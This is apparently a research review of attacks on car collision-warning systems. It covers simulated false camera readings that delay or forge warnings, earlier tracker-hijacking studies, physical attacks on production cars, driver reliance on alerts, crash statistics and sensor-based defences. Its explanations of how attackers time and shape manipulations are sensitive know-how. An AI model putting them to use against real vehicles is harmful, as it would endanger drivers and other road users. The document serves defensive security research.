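| Reacts in 1.6 s, brakes at 0.40g | Hits at 4.1 m/s | Hits at 7.5 m/s |

The simulated driver reacts faster than the average driver in Lee and colleagues' study but brakes more gently, and the two differences roughly cancel out. For a driver close to that average, the half-second still determines whether there is a crash.

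The true delay might be longer than half a second. Ma and colleagues assume that the light turns red in the first frame after the attack ends, but a filter needs time to recover from false readings. In the simplified filter used earlier, which gives each new measurement a weight of 0.2, the estimated closing speed would take another 0.35 seconds to rise enough to trigger a red light. The driver would then start braking about 6 m from the lead vehicle and hit it at about 7 m/s. The filter in the attack study also tracks acceleration, so its recovery time would differ.

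### A red light on a clear road

In the second scenario, the car again travels at 27 m/s, but the lead vehicle is moving faster, at 28 m/s. A third car follows 7 m behind at 27 m/s. The light should stay green.

The attacker tries to turn it red for 40 frames, or 2 seconds. The driver starts braking 1.2 seconds after the light turns red and stops braking 1.2 seconds after it changes back, so the braking also lasts 2 seconds. At 0.4g, the car loses 7.84 m/s. In that time the gap to the car behind shrinks by

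½ × 3.92 × 2² = 7.84 m

This is more than the 7 m available, so the cars collide if the driver behind does not react. The attack failed to turn the first of the 40 frames red, which shortens the braking to 1.95 seconds, but the gap still shrinks by about 7.5 m.

Ma and colleagues assume that the driver behind is also distracted, but this makes little difference with such a short gap. At 27 m/s, a gap of seven metres gives a headway of 0.26 seconds, which is the time the second car takes to cover it. Even a driver watching the road would probably hit the car ahead, because someone who brakes in the same way but takes 1.2 seconds to react would need a gap of 7.84 × 1.2 ≈ 9.4 m.

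At a more ordinary distance, the danger is much smaller. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 27 m, and would still have almost 18 m left after reacting in 1.2 seconds. The scenario therefore requires a car following dangerously closely, which false camera readings cannot cause.

### What planning adds

Ma and colleagues varied how long before the target period the attacker could begin changing the readings. When the attacker could start 1.25 seconds (25 frames) early, the attack on the real warning turned all ten target frames green and left every earlier frame yellow. A head start of 5 seconds did no better. With no head start, the attack missed one of the ten frames, and the total change to the readings was about 60% larger.

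The attempt without planning counts as a failure only because the team required ten green frames. The size of the miss in the published results implies that the filter still estimated a closing speed of about 2.7 m/s in the frame that was not green. At that speed, the light turns red at a distance of about 4 m. The lead vehicle was more than 20 m away, so the light should have been yellow. The simulated driver does not brake for yellow, so the crash should have happened anyway.

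The false alert is similar. Without a head start, the attack failed in the first three of the 40 frames, and Ma and colleagues conclude that there would be no collision. The driver would brake for 1.85 seconds, closing 6.7 m of the 7 m gap to the car behind. But the driver's car would then be travelling 7.3 m/s slower than that car, so the last 0.3 m would close in about 0.04 seconds, before either driver could react.

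Planning ahead matters more if the car can detect large jumps in its readings. The filter smooths its inputs, so an attacker who waits until the last moment has to make large changes, while one who starts early can spread them out. To test this, Ma and colleagues limited how far the attacker could shift any single reading in the delayed-warning scenario. Tighter limits forced the attacker to start earlier. With a limit of 14 units (metres or metres per second), none of the ten target frames turned green, while four did with a limit of 16 and all ten did with a limit of 18.

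The team also compared the planned attack with a greedy one, which pushes every camera reading as far as possible in the direction that helps the attacker. The results below are for a head start of 1.25 seconds.

| Scenario and attack | Target frames missed | Earlier frames that changed colour | Total change (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed warning, planned | 0 of 10 | 0 of 25 | 4,400 |
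| Delayed warning, greedy | 0 of 10 | 23 of 25 | 130,000 |
| False alert, planned | 1 of 40 | 14 of 25 | 76,000 |
| False alert, greedy | 0 of 40 | 25 of 25 | 170,000 |

The greedy attack produced the wanted lights at least as reliably as the planned attack, but it also changed the lights beforehand. In the delayed-warning scenario, it turned earlier yellow lights green, which a driver might never notice, since Ma and colleagues note that many production cars show only the red warning. In the false-alert scenario, it turned earlier green lights red, so the driver would brake sooner and for longer than the attacker intended. The planned attack changed some green lights only to yellow. The greedy attack therefore works about as well against the driver, and the planned attack's main advantage is against software that looks for suspicious readings, which the simulated car did not have.

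Even with planning, the false alert required about 17 times as much total change as the delayed warning. The attacker had to manipulate four times as many frames and make a vehicle that was pulling away seem near and closing fast. In these two scenarios at least, delaying a real warning was much easier than creating a false one.

### A driver who only watches the light

The simulated driver responds only to the light. According to the appendix, any change of colour restarts the driver's reaction time. If a red light flickered to yellow for a twentieth of a second, the driver would need another 1.2 seconds of red before braking. This is odd, because a real person who had already begun to look up would not start over.

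In the delayed-warning scenario, the simulated driver does not look up during the extra half-second, though many real drivers would. In Lee and colleagues' study, distracted drivers with no warning still avoided a collision in more than half of the emergencies. The simulation therefore shows that a crash can happen, but a real driver would be less likely to crash than the simulated one, perhaps much less likely. Still, the assumption that the driver does not look up is modest, because someone absorbed in a phone only has to stay absorbed for half a second longer.

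The false-alert scenario makes a stronger assumption, that the driver brakes for two seconds with no danger in sight. The simulated driver loses 7.84 m/s, whereas drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment lost an average of 0.23 m/s after a false alert. About a third of the drivers in the experiment braked. Even if their braking caused all of the lost speed, they slowed by less than 0.7 m/s on average. If the driver behind responded 1.2 seconds later, the gap between the cars would shrink by less than a metre during that delay.

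The second scenario is much less convincing than the first as a prediction of what people would do, because a typical driver who looks up will see the lead vehicle pulling away and has no reason to keep braking. Drivers could still react more strongly in the attack, because the red light stays on for two seconds, they might blame the car ahead for it, and distracted drivers on public roads kept braking for false warnings after attentive drivers had stopped doing so. An occasional driver may well brake hard.

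The simulation also leaves out automatic emergency braking (AEB). In the delayed-warning scenario, the false readings stop 1.25 seconds before the driver touches the brake. An AEB system would have correct readings throughout that time, even if it used the same camera and tracker, and might well brake before the driver did. The attacker would probably have to keep the false readings going for longer to defeat AEB as well. The 2025 simulator tests by Chen and colleagues include automatic braking and driver intervention, so they are a better guide to how an attack would affect a car with AEB.

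### The radar disagreed

The attacker had to be able to shift camera readings by up to 18 units to turn all ten target frames green, and most of the change was to the speed. The radar still correctly measured the gap closing at 10 m/s. A full shift of 18 m/s would make the camera show the same vehicle moving away at 8 m/s. The simulated system combined the two readings without checking whether they agreed.

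The size of the shift makes sense if the filter weights the two sensors similarly, because half of the input would then have to be wrong by 20 m/s to cancel out a closing speed of 10 m/s. The unaltered radar data did not stop the attack, but they roughly doubled the error the attacker had to introduce.

A car that can detect a mismatch of 18 m/s is not necessarily safe. The attacker in this study aimed for green, which requires the filter to estimate that the lead vehicle is no longer getting closer, but yellow would have kept the simulated driver from braking just as well. If the estimated distance was correct, an estimated closing speed of about 9.3 m/s would have kept the light yellow for the whole half-second. So an error of about 1 m/s in the estimate could have done the same harm as one of 10 m/s, and would have been much harder to tell from ordinary noise.

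The attack left other traces too. The simulated camera system calculates speed from the change in distance between frames, so an 18 m/s error in speed should come with a distance error that changes by 0.9 m per frame. But the attacker could change the two separately, and mostly changed the speed. In the false-alert scenario, the limits on distance and speed did not stop the manipulation from making the filter estimate that the lead vehicle was slowing at around 30 m/s², over four times the hardest braking of the Volvo that Jansson and colleagues tested.

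The simulation also lacked some of the protection in the original MathWorks design. Ma and colleagues assumed a single lead vehicle with one filter and left out the step that matches detections to tracks, which can reject a detection that lies too far from the prediction. They removed outliers from the camera data and filled in missing readings before the attack rather than after it. Their results therefore can't show whether these ordinary precautions would have caught the false readings.

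However, a check for sudden jumps that is strict enough to stop an attacker would sometimes reject readings no one had tampered with, because the camera data contained outliers even before the attack. When the software drew its box slightly in the wrong place, it could pick up the depth of a different object, and both the measured distance and speed would change dramatically.

The attack could also easily fail if the attacker's model of the filter were slightly wrong. The method makes the smallest possible change, so it keeps the filter's estimate only just within the range for the wanted colour. Ma and colleagues tested only an attacker who knew the filter exactly.

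### Earlier and later attacks on tracking

The idea of attacking a car's tracker came from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which studied driving software that uses a single camera. Much of the earlier research had tried to stop software from detecting an object in individual images. Jia and colleagues pointed out that a tracker makes such attacks very difficult. With typical settings at 30 frames a second, the tracker keeps following a lost object for 60 frames, so an attack would have to hide the object in 60 frames in a row. They calculated that even an attack that worked in 98% of frames would not be enough.

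They moved the object's apparent position slightly instead of hiding it. The tracker then calculates a false direction of travel and keeps following it even after the detections return to normal. On 20 clips of recorded driving, the attack needed two or three manipulated frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that targeted only detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

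The tracker's safeguards prolong the effect. A parked car that seems to move into the lane can remain there as a phantom for two seconds. A lead vehicle that seems to move out of the lane can disappear for 0.2 seconds, because the tracker waits for six detections before it accepts the real vehicle as a new object. This delay is slightly longer than the 0.18-second margin in the delayed-warning scenario.

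Ma and colleagues object that a briefly hijacked track does not reliably produce a wrong alert. Jia and colleagues did not model an alert rule, a driver or a second sensor. Their attack is closer to the physical world in one respect, since it changes part of the camera image, whereas Ma and colleagues change the numbers the camera system outputs. Neither study carried out its attack on a moving car.

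Later work has tried to close these gaps. *Stochastic MPC Based Attacks on Object Tracking in Autonomous Driving Systems* applies the same kind of forward planning to a tracker that relies on several sensors. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the shared surname, present a hijacking attack on camera perception designed for the physical world. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) includes human drivers and tests an attack on camera-based cruise control with a real vehicle, recorded driving data and a driving simulator. The attack caused hazards far more often than simpler attacks did, but the study also emphasises how much human drivers and basic safety systems did to prevent hazards.

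### What has worked on real cars

Most tests on production cars have targeted functions other than collision warning. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Around the same time, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, caused a Tesla to enter the wrong lane by making small changes to the road surface, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*. The security company McAfee used electrical tape in a similar demonstration, Fortune (2020) reported. These tests showed that such attacks are possible, but each involved only one system, so they could not establish how many cars were vulnerable.

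The best evidence on that question comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025. They tested three published methods for hiding traffic signs from software on four popular production car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 failed in every run. The other two worked in all three runs, but only against one car model's recognition of stop signs. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested the attacks on academic software.

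One reason was that three of the four cars stored the signs they detected. After detecting a sign for one second, they still acted on it a minute later, when they passed the place where it had stood. An attack on such a car therefore has to work only once to create a false sign, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

These results do not show how often attacks on collision warnings would succeed. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph in sunshine in an empty rooftop car park. A sign also stays where it is, so a car can safely keep it in memory for a minute, but the position of a moving vehicle is out of date within seconds. More generally, an attack that works on one component or car often fails on another.

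Which kind of error is easier to cause also depends on the system. For the cars that remembered signs, adding something false was easier than hiding something real. Ma and colleagues' two scenarios suggest the opposite for collision warnings. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested several driving programs in CARLA and found that attacks causing needless stops often worked across programs, while attacks with other aims usually had to be adapted to each one. An attacker without detailed knowledge of a car may therefore find it easier to cause needless braking than to suppress an alert at a precise moment.

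Several recent studies have used parts of a production car or a research vehicle instead of a complete production system. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, among other cameras, to record a car with flashing emergency lights, then ran the video through four publicly available object detectors. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and in three of the detectors they fell below 0.4 at times. The effect was strongest in the dark, and adding a tracker did not remove it.

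Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's own detector, so their result does not show that a Tesla would fail to detect the vehicle. The same lights could, however, confuse a car by accident or in a deliberate attack. When the team reported the problem, NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its reward programme for reporting security flaws.

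*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested an attack on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Mirrors made the vehicle's laser sensor detect an obstacle that wasn't there, and the vehicle braked so abruptly that a car behind would probably have hit it. This is stronger evidence of physical harm than a simulation can give, but it comes from a self-driving system, where no person decides whether to brake.

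Radar can be attacked too, so Ma and colleagues' simulation favours the defender by assuming the radar has not been tampered with. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, describes an experiment in which interference stopped a Tesla Model S's radar from detecting obstacles. In other experiments it covers, attacks made radars report nonexistent objects or miss real ones. *MadRadar* (Hunt and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates the target radar's configuration during an attack. Most earlier attacks that created false objects required the attacker to know the configuration in advance.

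Attacks often fail somewhere between the sensor and the brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier findings that an attack can hide objects from a detector more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on the complete driving system. The most relevant example for collision warnings is *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a simulation of cars that share what their sensors detect. Some of its attacks led to collisions at 12 to 14 km/h. In one failed attempt, a Kalman filter filtered out almost all of a very small false shift. In another, the manipulation got through the tracker and the prediction software, but the phantom car was so far ahead that the real car did not need to brake.

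## Does reliance on warnings make an attack more harmful?

When a false reading gets through to the warning light, the result depends partly on what the driver was doing. Someone who was watching the road may lose nothing. Someone who was waiting for the alert may be worse off than a driver whose car never had a warning system. The argument that reliance makes attacks more harmful has four premises:

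1. Drivers with a warning system watch the road less, or wait for the alert before they act.
2. When the alert stays silent, they brake later than drivers without a warning system.
3. An attacker can choose a moment when that delay matters.
4. The driver gets no sign that someone has tampered with the alert.

The conclusion that suppressing an alert does more harm than just removing the warning's benefit depends only on drivers braking late. Less attention to the road would explain the late braking. An attack would be worse than an ordinary fault because the attacker would choose the moment and the driver would see no sign that anything was wrong.

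### The reliance penalty

Consider a critical event, in which the driver must brake to avoid hitting the car ahead. Let u be the risk of a crash for an unaided driver, w the risk with a working alert, and s the risk when the alert is silent but the driver trusts it. The harm of suppressing the alert is then

s − w = (u − w) + (s − u)

Here u − w is the lost benefit of the warning, and s − u is the reliance penalty, the extra risk from having trusted the system.

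With the invented values u = 0.20, w = 0.10 and s = 0.30, suppressing the alert raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.30. Half of this increase is lost benefit and half is reliance penalty, so reliance doubles the harm.

The system can still be worth having. If a share f of alerts fail, the average risk is (1 − f)w + fs, which stays below u as long as

f < (u − w) / (s − w)

With the invented values, the limit is 0.10/0.20, so the system lowers average risk if it fails in fewer than half of critical events. If one alert in ten fails, the average risk is 0.12, compared with 0.20 without the system. The earlier worst-case calculation with Lee and colleagues' collision rates used the same formula with s set to 1.

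All this assumes that drivers get into critical events equally often with and without the system. If drivers with the system follow more closely or look away more, they will have more critical events. The number of these events would have to double to cancel the benefit of a perfect system, but a rise of two thirds would be enough if one alert in ten failed.

### Do drivers watch the road less?

Behavioural adaptation is researchers' term for unintended changes in behaviour after a safety measure is introduced. The newest evidence concerns partial automation. In a simulator, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) found that drivers shifted their gaze to the speedometer a third as often under automation as in manual driving, but to a tablet about 1.75 times as often. These counts don't show how long drivers looked away or whether they would have missed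 a hazard. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) cites earlier studies in which drivers using partial automation with their hands off the wheel looked less at the centre of the road and at safety-critical areas.

Studies on real roads suggest the same. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed three groups who drove for four weeks with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. In the last two weeks, the odds that drivers were distracted or had both hands off the wheel were higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. These odds had risen since the first two weeks in two of the groups. They were high from the start in the third, and IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that drivers in that group were distracted more than 30% of the time while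 using the system.

Drivers choose when to switch on partial automation, and they may do so mostly on easy stretches where they would look away more anyway. That could explain part of the difference from manual driving, but it explains the rise over time in two of the groups less convincingly.

Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, had a weaker effect. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people driving a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with it on than when driving manually. They became more likely to do so as they got used to the system, but they did not text more often.

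In a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists, 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do (Claims Journal, *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds*, 2026). The survey measured only opinions, and the brake maker Brembo financed it.

A collision warning gives the driver much less reason to look away than a system that does some of the driving. The evidence on warnings alone is older and more mixed. *Behavioral adaptation caused by predictive warning systems* tested warnings of the tail end of a traffic jam, with a display that showed drivers whether a warning was currently possible. When a warning was possible, drivers reached higher top speeds, let the time to collision fall lower and worked harder on a secondary task. Older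 drivers accounted for most of the closer approaches, and younger drivers for most of the extra work on the secondary task.

Reinmüller (2019), in *Towards the Adaptation of Warning Driver Assistance*, had 48 drivers try two collision warnings in a simulator. One warned at a fixed time to collision, while the other warned earlier when it detected that the driver was distracted. For most of the experiment no emergency occurred, so drivers were responding only to what they expected the system to do. They followed more closely with the system that adapted to distraction. They did not generally spend more time on the secondary task with it, but those who could see on a display whether it had classified them as distracted did spend more. Every driver had some form of warning, so the experiment doesn't show how either system compares with no warning.

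Two large US field tests are more reassuring. In one, 108 people each drove a Honda Accord with several kinds of crash warning for six weeks. They followed the car ahead slightly more closely with the warnings on, but did not take on more secondary tasks. The other test compared a week without assistance with three weeks with a collision warning and adaptive cruise control. In 890 short video clips, drivers were no more likely to be doing something other than driving with the systems than without them. Lees and Lee also found no effect on the time drivers spent on a touchscreen.

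So the claim that drivers watch the road less is well supported for partial automation, but not for warnings alone. However, both field tests predate today's phone habits. Drivers can also wait for a warning without looking away, as the attentive drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator study may have done.

### Do drivers brake later when the alert stays silent?

Nine drivers did so in the experiment by Abe and colleagues, but the drives without a system came last, so practice could explain part of the difference. Mahr, Cao and colleagues (2010), in *What if it Suddenly Fails?*, used the opposite order. Their 32 drivers travelled at 120 km/h on a simulated two-lane, one-way highway with no other traffic. When an obstacle appeared, they had to brake or change lanes, depending on where it was.

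The drivers first did this unaided, then completed a long series of trials with warnings that described each obstacle, its position and its distance. About 16% of the warnings were false, but every obstacle had a warning until the very end, when two appeared without one. Like the obstacles in the unaided drives, these two became visible at 70 m, which gave the driver 2.1 seconds to respond. Mahr and colleagues counted every late, wrong or absent response as a failure.

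| Task | Failures without a system | Failures with working alerts | Failures with silent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 7.0% | Very few | 84.4% |
| Changing lanes | 31.3% | Very few | 56.3% |
| Both | 19.1% | 1.4% | 70.3% |

If these failure rates approximate crash risks, the lost benefit is 17.7 percentage points and the reliance penalty is 51.2 points. Reliance would then nearly quadruple the harm, and the system would reduce crash risk overall only if it missed less than about 26% of obstacles.

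At the first silent obstacle, which always required braking, 23 of the 32 drivers did not react at all. Practice can't explain this, since it should have made drivers better by the end of the experiment. Fatigue may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to have raised braking failures from 7% to 84%.

Mahr and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a reliance penalty can exist, but a poor guide to its size for a collision warning. Their warnings came before the obstacles were visible and told drivers what to expect, so drivers had little reason to search an empty road. A driver following another car, by contrast, can see that car all along. The failures were not crashes, and drivers had only two seconds to respond, so a modest delay could turn a success into a failure.

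Reinmüller separated the two parts of the harm more directly in another simulator experiment with 48 drivers. A standard system always gave a visual warning. An adaptive system added a jerk of the brakes or a vibration when the driver was distracted, but it gave the wrong type of warning in 20% of braking events. A distracted driver could therefore get the same visual warning from either system, but would have expected a stronger warning only from the adaptive one.

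The wrong warnings impaired distracted drivers' responses because drivers lost the help of the stronger signal (u − w) and because the system had violated their expectations (s − u). The fault was milder than a missing alert, since drivers still got a warning.

Reinmüller also found that drivers may need to know what to expect from a warning before they can rely on it. In a test-track experiment with 46 participants, a signal weaker than expected slowed responses only in the group that knew how the system chose its signals.

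*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* cites a study in which drivers using partial automation braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the system did not respond to a braking car ahead. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that delay shortens the gap by 10 to 15 m. But the paper also cites research showing that drivers who know a system's limits and have experience using it can brake as quickly as in manual driving. The practised drivers in Koustanai and colleagues' experiment also did well.

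These exceptions are the best reason to doubt that the penalty is inevitable, though they may not help much against an attack. A driver can learn that a system does not detect crossing traffic and watch for it, but an attack can suppress an alert in a situation the system has always handled well.

### Can an attacker choose the moment?

An attack differs from a fault most in its timing. A random fault rarely coincides with a dangerous approach, but the simulated attack by Ma and colleagues delayed the red light exactly when half a second determined whether the cars collided.

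This limits what the break-even calculation can show. A system that fails in 1% of critical events is clearly worthwhile for drivers as a group, but for a driver under attack, the chance of failure may be close to 100%, and the risk is s.

However, an attacker who controls the alert can cause harm only if the car is closing on another vehicle and the driver fails to notice. False readings can hide that danger but don't create it, and an attacker outside the car usually can't tell whether the driver is looking at a phone.

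Suppose suppressing an alert has no effect on a driver who is watching the road, but adds 0.20 to the crash risk of one who isn't. If drivers are looking away in 30% of the events an attacker targets, each suppressed alert adds an average of only 0.06 to crash risk. The attacker could raise the total risk by repeating the attack, but each attempt gives the driver or the car another chance to detect it.

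### Can the driver tell that something is wrong?

Collision warning systems are silent almost all the time, so drivers can't tell from silence alone whether the road is safe or an attack has suppressed an alert. In Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' experiment, some drivers did not notice even a complete failure of adaptive cruise control.

Most drivers notice that the warning system has failed, but too late for that event. In Abe and colleagues' experiments, missing alerts reduced trust more than false alerts did. Mahr and colleagues' drivers handled the second obstacle without a warning better than the first, even though it required a lane change, which had been the harder task in the unaided drives. An attack that the driver notices therefore probably makes the next one less effective.

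A driver who looks up can also see the danger directly, whatever the alert says. The lack of a sign is therefore a serious problem mainly for drivers who aren't looking. It also results from how current systems are designed, which could change. When a car's radar and camera disagree, the car has evidence of a problem and could report it to the driver. Yang and colleagues' study of lane keeping systems suggests that today's cars don't report such problems reliably.

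### What crash statistics add

Crash records provide rough counterparts of u and w, but not of s, because they don't show whether an alert failed. They also don't usually show how many miles each car drove in heavy traffic. The largest studies get around the missing mileage by comparing how often cars hit another car from behind with how often they are hit from behind. A front crash prevention system should reduce only the first number. If cars without the system hit another car 100 times for every 100 times they are hit, and cars with it hit another car 51 times for every 100 times they are hit, the estimated reduction is 49%.

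Aukema, Berman and colleagues used this method in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, adjusting for factors such as driver age and weather. They estimated that forward collision warning (FCW) alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16% (95% confidence interval 13% to 20%), and that FCW combined with automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced them by 49%. PARTS, the partnership of carmakers and government behind that study, has since published *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which covers newer cars but gives no figure for FCW alone because too few new models have FCW without AEB.

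An earlier study, *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), instead compared crashes per insured vehicle in 22 US states between cars with an optional system and the same models without it. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) gives the updated results.

| Crashes or cars studied | Reduction with FCW alone | Reduction with FCW and AEB |
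|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 2010–2014 | 27% | 50% |
| Model years 2015–2020 | 16% | 49% |
| Model years 2015–2023 | No estimate | 49% |

In the newest data, the combined systems reduced crashes by 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6% for 2021–2023. They reduced crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3% and those with serious or fatal injuries by 41.8%.

These figures are the strongest evidence that reliance on warnings does not cancel their benefit. They include the effects of everything drivers did with the systems in ordinary use, such as looking away, following more closely, ignoring alerts and waiting for alerts that never came. Even with these effects, cars with FCW crash less often than cars without it.

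The method overstates a system's effectiveness if needless braking causes more drivers to run into equipped cars from behind, because this raises the number of struck cars. The studies also record only whether a car had the system, not whether it was switched on, which would tend to make the system look less effective.

The 16% for FCW alone is far below the 80.7% that Lee and colleagues measured for an early warning in their simulator. Their drivers were all distracted, and every event was an emergency in which a warning could help. In real traffic, many drivers are already watching the road, and some have switched the warning off. Behavioural adaptation may also have reduced the benefit, but the crash data can't show by how much.

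If warnings reduced risk by less, fewer failures would cancel their benefit. If an unaided driver's risk is 0.20, a 16% reduction gives w = 0.168. With s still at 0.30, about three quarters of the harm from a suppressed alert would come from reliance, and the system would reduce overall risk only if it failed in less than 24% of critical events. In practice, drivers probably rely less on a system that helps them less, which would also lower s.

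In cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), the harm from an attack depends largely on whether one false reading can disable both AEB and the forward collision warning (FCW). If AEB uses an independent sensor, it may still brake when the warning fails to sound, so the crash risk is lower than s. If both use the same corrupted estimate, the driver loses a combined benefit about three times as large as that of FCW alone.

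### Does distrust protect drivers?

A driver who has learned to ignore alerts is harder to mislead with forged warnings, but also benefits less from true ones.

Suppose a driver acts on a share c of all warnings. Over a year there are T true warnings, each of which reduces crash risk by b if the driver acts on it, and F forged ones, each of which adds a risk h. The net benefit is

c × (Tb − Fh)

Lowering c helps only if Fh is greater than Tb, that is, if forged warnings do more harm in total than true ones do good. If b is 0.10 and h is 0.01, forged warnings would have to outnumber true ones by more than ten to one. Distrust is a bad defence unless attacks are very common. It is better for drivers to look up at every warning and brake only if they see a reason to, because then they respond differently to true and forged warnings.

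A forged warning could distract a driver who never brakes. In a simulator experiment, *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* tested warnings of a broken-down vehicle that drivers could not yet see. Before it came into view, warned drivers took their eyes off the driving task for 1.83 seconds on average, compared with 0.43 seconds for unwarned drivers. Nearly all the warned drivers were looking at the speedometer, where the warning appeared. At 100 km/h, a car travels 39 m in the extra 1.4 seconds. A simple red symbol near the line of sight would probably take less time to read.

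Distrust does not necessarily remove the reliance penalty. Earlier research summarised by Mahr and colleagues suggests that false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. False alarms could therefore raise w without lowering s. In the example, if w rises from 0.10 to 0.15 and s stays at 0.30, the system stops being worthwhile when it fails a third of the time, rather than half.

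Some drivers would go further and turn the system off. Reinmüller cites a field test in which nearly a third of drivers would have done so if they could, because they found the warnings a nuisance. Turning it off would protect them from forged and suppressed alerts, but their risk would return to u in every critical event. An attacker who sets off many false alerts could therefore do lasting damage even if nobody crashes during the attack.

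### One weakness in many cars

Cars of the same model run much the same software. Hyundai's 2026 recall covered more than 400,000 vehicles with the same badly tuned camera software. The bad tuning was unintentional, but a weakness that an attacker could exploit might be just as widespread.

Suppose 400,000 cars share such a weakness and together have 40,000 critical events a year. With the invented risks, they would have 8,000 crashes a year without a warning system and 4,000 with a working one. If an attacker suppressed 1% of the alerts, 400 drivers would get no warning and there would be 80 more crashes. The system would still prevent 3,920 crashes a year.

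Doubling the number of cars would double both the benefit and the harm, so the break-even share of failures would stay at a half. But a weakness common to all the cars makes a high share of failures more likely, because an attacker who has found a method for one car can use it on the others with little extra effort. Independent faults would spread 400 silent alerts over the year, while an attack could concentrate them in one city on one day, when emergency services might not cope.

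Clustering also makes each failure more dangerous. When a car brakes needlessly, the driver behind normally has a collision warning too. If the attack exploits a weakness that both cars share, the second driver loses that protection.

Reaching many cars at once is much harder than fooling one. Someone who misleads a camera with an object or a light beside the road affects only the cars that pass it. Attacking many cars simultaneously would need a common route into them, such as software updates or a network connection. Differences between models also limit the damage. The few traffic sign attacks that worked in Wang and colleagues' tests worked on only one car model. The twenty carmakers whose pledge IIHS has tracked do not all use the same system, so a weakness in one would not necessarily affect the others, even though AEB is nearly universal.

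### Attacks on public roads

Researchers carried out the demonstrations on real vehicles, including Keen Security Lab's markings on the road surface and the mirrors that made an Autoware vehicle brake. None of them documents a malicious attack on a collision warning on a public road, so there is no record from which to estimate how often attacks cause alerts to fail. Concern about these attacks is based on what is possible rather than on past harm.

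Such an attack may have happened even though none is on record. If an attacker suppressed an alert, the resulting crash would look like ordinary inattention, and a driver who had been using a phone would have good reason not to mention the missing warning. A forged alert or needless braking would look like the many complaints that dealers could not reproduce.

Newer cars may leave better evidence. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* notes that a revised UN regulation, in force since October 2022, will lead new vehicles to store the activity of driver assistance systems for up to five seconds before a collision. In Ma and colleagues' delayed-warning scenario, about 4.2 seconds pass between the first false reading and the impact, so the record would be just long enough to cover the attack. It could show that the warning came late, but investigators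 would also need the sensor readings to tell whether the cause was an ordinary camera error or an attack.

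## Protecting the tracking and braking systems

In Ma and colleagues' simulated attack, the radar measured the closing speed correctly throughout, but the filter blended its readings with false ones from the camera. A car can make better use of a sensor that is still correct by sending its readings to a separate braking system, or by comparing the sensors' readings before combining them and changing its behaviour when they conflict.

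### Giving the brakes their own sensor

In a driving simulator, Chen and colleagues tested a separate data source for automatic emergency braking (AEB) on OpenPilot, the open-source driver assistance software. OpenPilot steers and controls speed, so the tests concern partial automation, not a warning system alone. The car cruised at 50 mph (80 km/h) and approached slower traffic from 60 or 230 m away. In four of the six scenarios, the lead vehicle kept a steady speed, sped up, slowed down or braked to a stop. In the other two, another car cut in or the nearer of two cars ahead changed lanes.

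The team imitated the effect of a misleading printed patch by changing the output of the camera software directly. One attack made the lead vehicle seem 10 m too far away at longer range and 38 m too far away once the true gap fell below 20 m. Another altered the curve of the car's intended path by 3%, and a mixed attack did both. The team ran each combination ten times, for a total of 360 simulations, or 120 per attack, then ran them again with different protections switched on.

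The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to respond to a collision warning or to a visible sign of danger, such as a gap of less than one car length. The driver then braked hard, or steered back if the car was drifting out of its lane. Separate safety checks blocked commands outside a fixed range, such as braking harder than 3.5 m/s².

In every run without protection, the car collided or left its lane. The table shows the share of these accidents that each protection prevented.

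| Protection | False distance | False path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with the corrupted data | 19.17% | 40.00% | 25.83% |
| AEB with an independent source | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and safety checks | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with the corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with an independent source | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

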